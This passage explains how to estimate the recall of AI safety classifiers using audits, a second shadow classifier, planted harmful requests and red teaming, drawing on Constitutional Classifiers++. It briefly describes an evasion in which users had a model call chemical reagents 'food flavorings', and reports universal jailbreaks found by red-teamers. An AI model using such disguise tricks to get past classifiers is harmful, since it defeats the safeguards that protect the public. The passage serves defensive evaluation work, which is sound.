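Suppose reviewers split their 10,000 readings equally between the highest-scoring unflagged requests and a random sample of the rest. They find eight harmful requests in the first half and none in the second. If they assume the lower-scoring requests contain no more harm, recall is 90 of 98, or 92%. Without that assumption, about 600 further misses remain possible because the random sample is now only 5,000 requests, so the guaranteed recall drops to 13%.

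Sampling by score therefore works only if the classifier gives its misses fairly high scores. That assumption is reasonable for borderline requests but unsafe for disguised ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks in which users had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which can look harmless to a classifier that reads only the output.

A second classifier can help find such cases. Suppose it runs in shadow mode on the same traffic and catches 80 harmful requests, 72 of which the first classifier also caught. This suggests that the first classifier's recall is 72 in 80, or 90%. The estimate assumes that the two classifiers' misses are independent. Suppose the first classifier caught 90 of 100 harmful requests, and 20 more used a code that neither classifier can decode. The estimate would stay at 90%, but the true recall would be 90 in 120, or 75%. The probe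 and the Haiku-based classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* agreed with each other less than two external classifiers did, which makes them a better pair for this purpose. However, both were trained on similar data and may miss some of the same requests.

### Planted requests

An operator can also send known harmful requests through the live system from test accounts, keeping any harmful answers away from users. If the classifier catches 270 of 300, recall on these requests is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. This estimate is far more precise than the one from the audit of 10,000 unflagged requests, and it requires no search for rare events. Planted requests also test the software around the classifier, so they could reveal a fault like the 128 extra tokens.

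The precision applies only to the kind of request that the operator planted. Suppose half of the real attacks resemble the planted ones, and the classifier catches 90% of those but 20% of the rest. The true recall is then 55%, however many requests the operator plants. The 4.4% figure has the same limitation because it comes from 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. Operators can reduce this limitation by planting recently discovered attacks that the classifier hasn't trained on, and by reporting recall separately for each type of attack.

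Planted requests need more care when the classifier has a memory. They may form their own cluster and make each other easier to catch, or make the classifier more suspicious of similar harmless requests. Running the test on a copy of the memory and discarding the copy afterwards is safer.

### Red teams

Red teams look for requests that nobody thought to plant. Their results measure how hard a system is to break, not the share of harmful requests it catches (its recall). *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red teaming found one in the final system over about 198,000 queries. Anyone who learned that attack could reuse it. If it spread among users before the operator noticed, recall on real traffic could fall sharply while the rate at which red teams discover vulnerabilities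 stayed the same.

One vulnerability is also too few for a firm comparison. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, about 12% of campaigns of that size would turn up one or none. The final system may well be more robust, but this difference could be chance. The researchers had also changed some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

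Whether people get past a classifier depends on who they are and how long they try. Anthropic's public demonstration of the first system ran for seven days in February 2025, and the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was good enough. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the test, though it could do so in a live service.

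Participants in the bounty program for the two-stage system without a probe found no universal jailbreaks. Expert red-teamers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.
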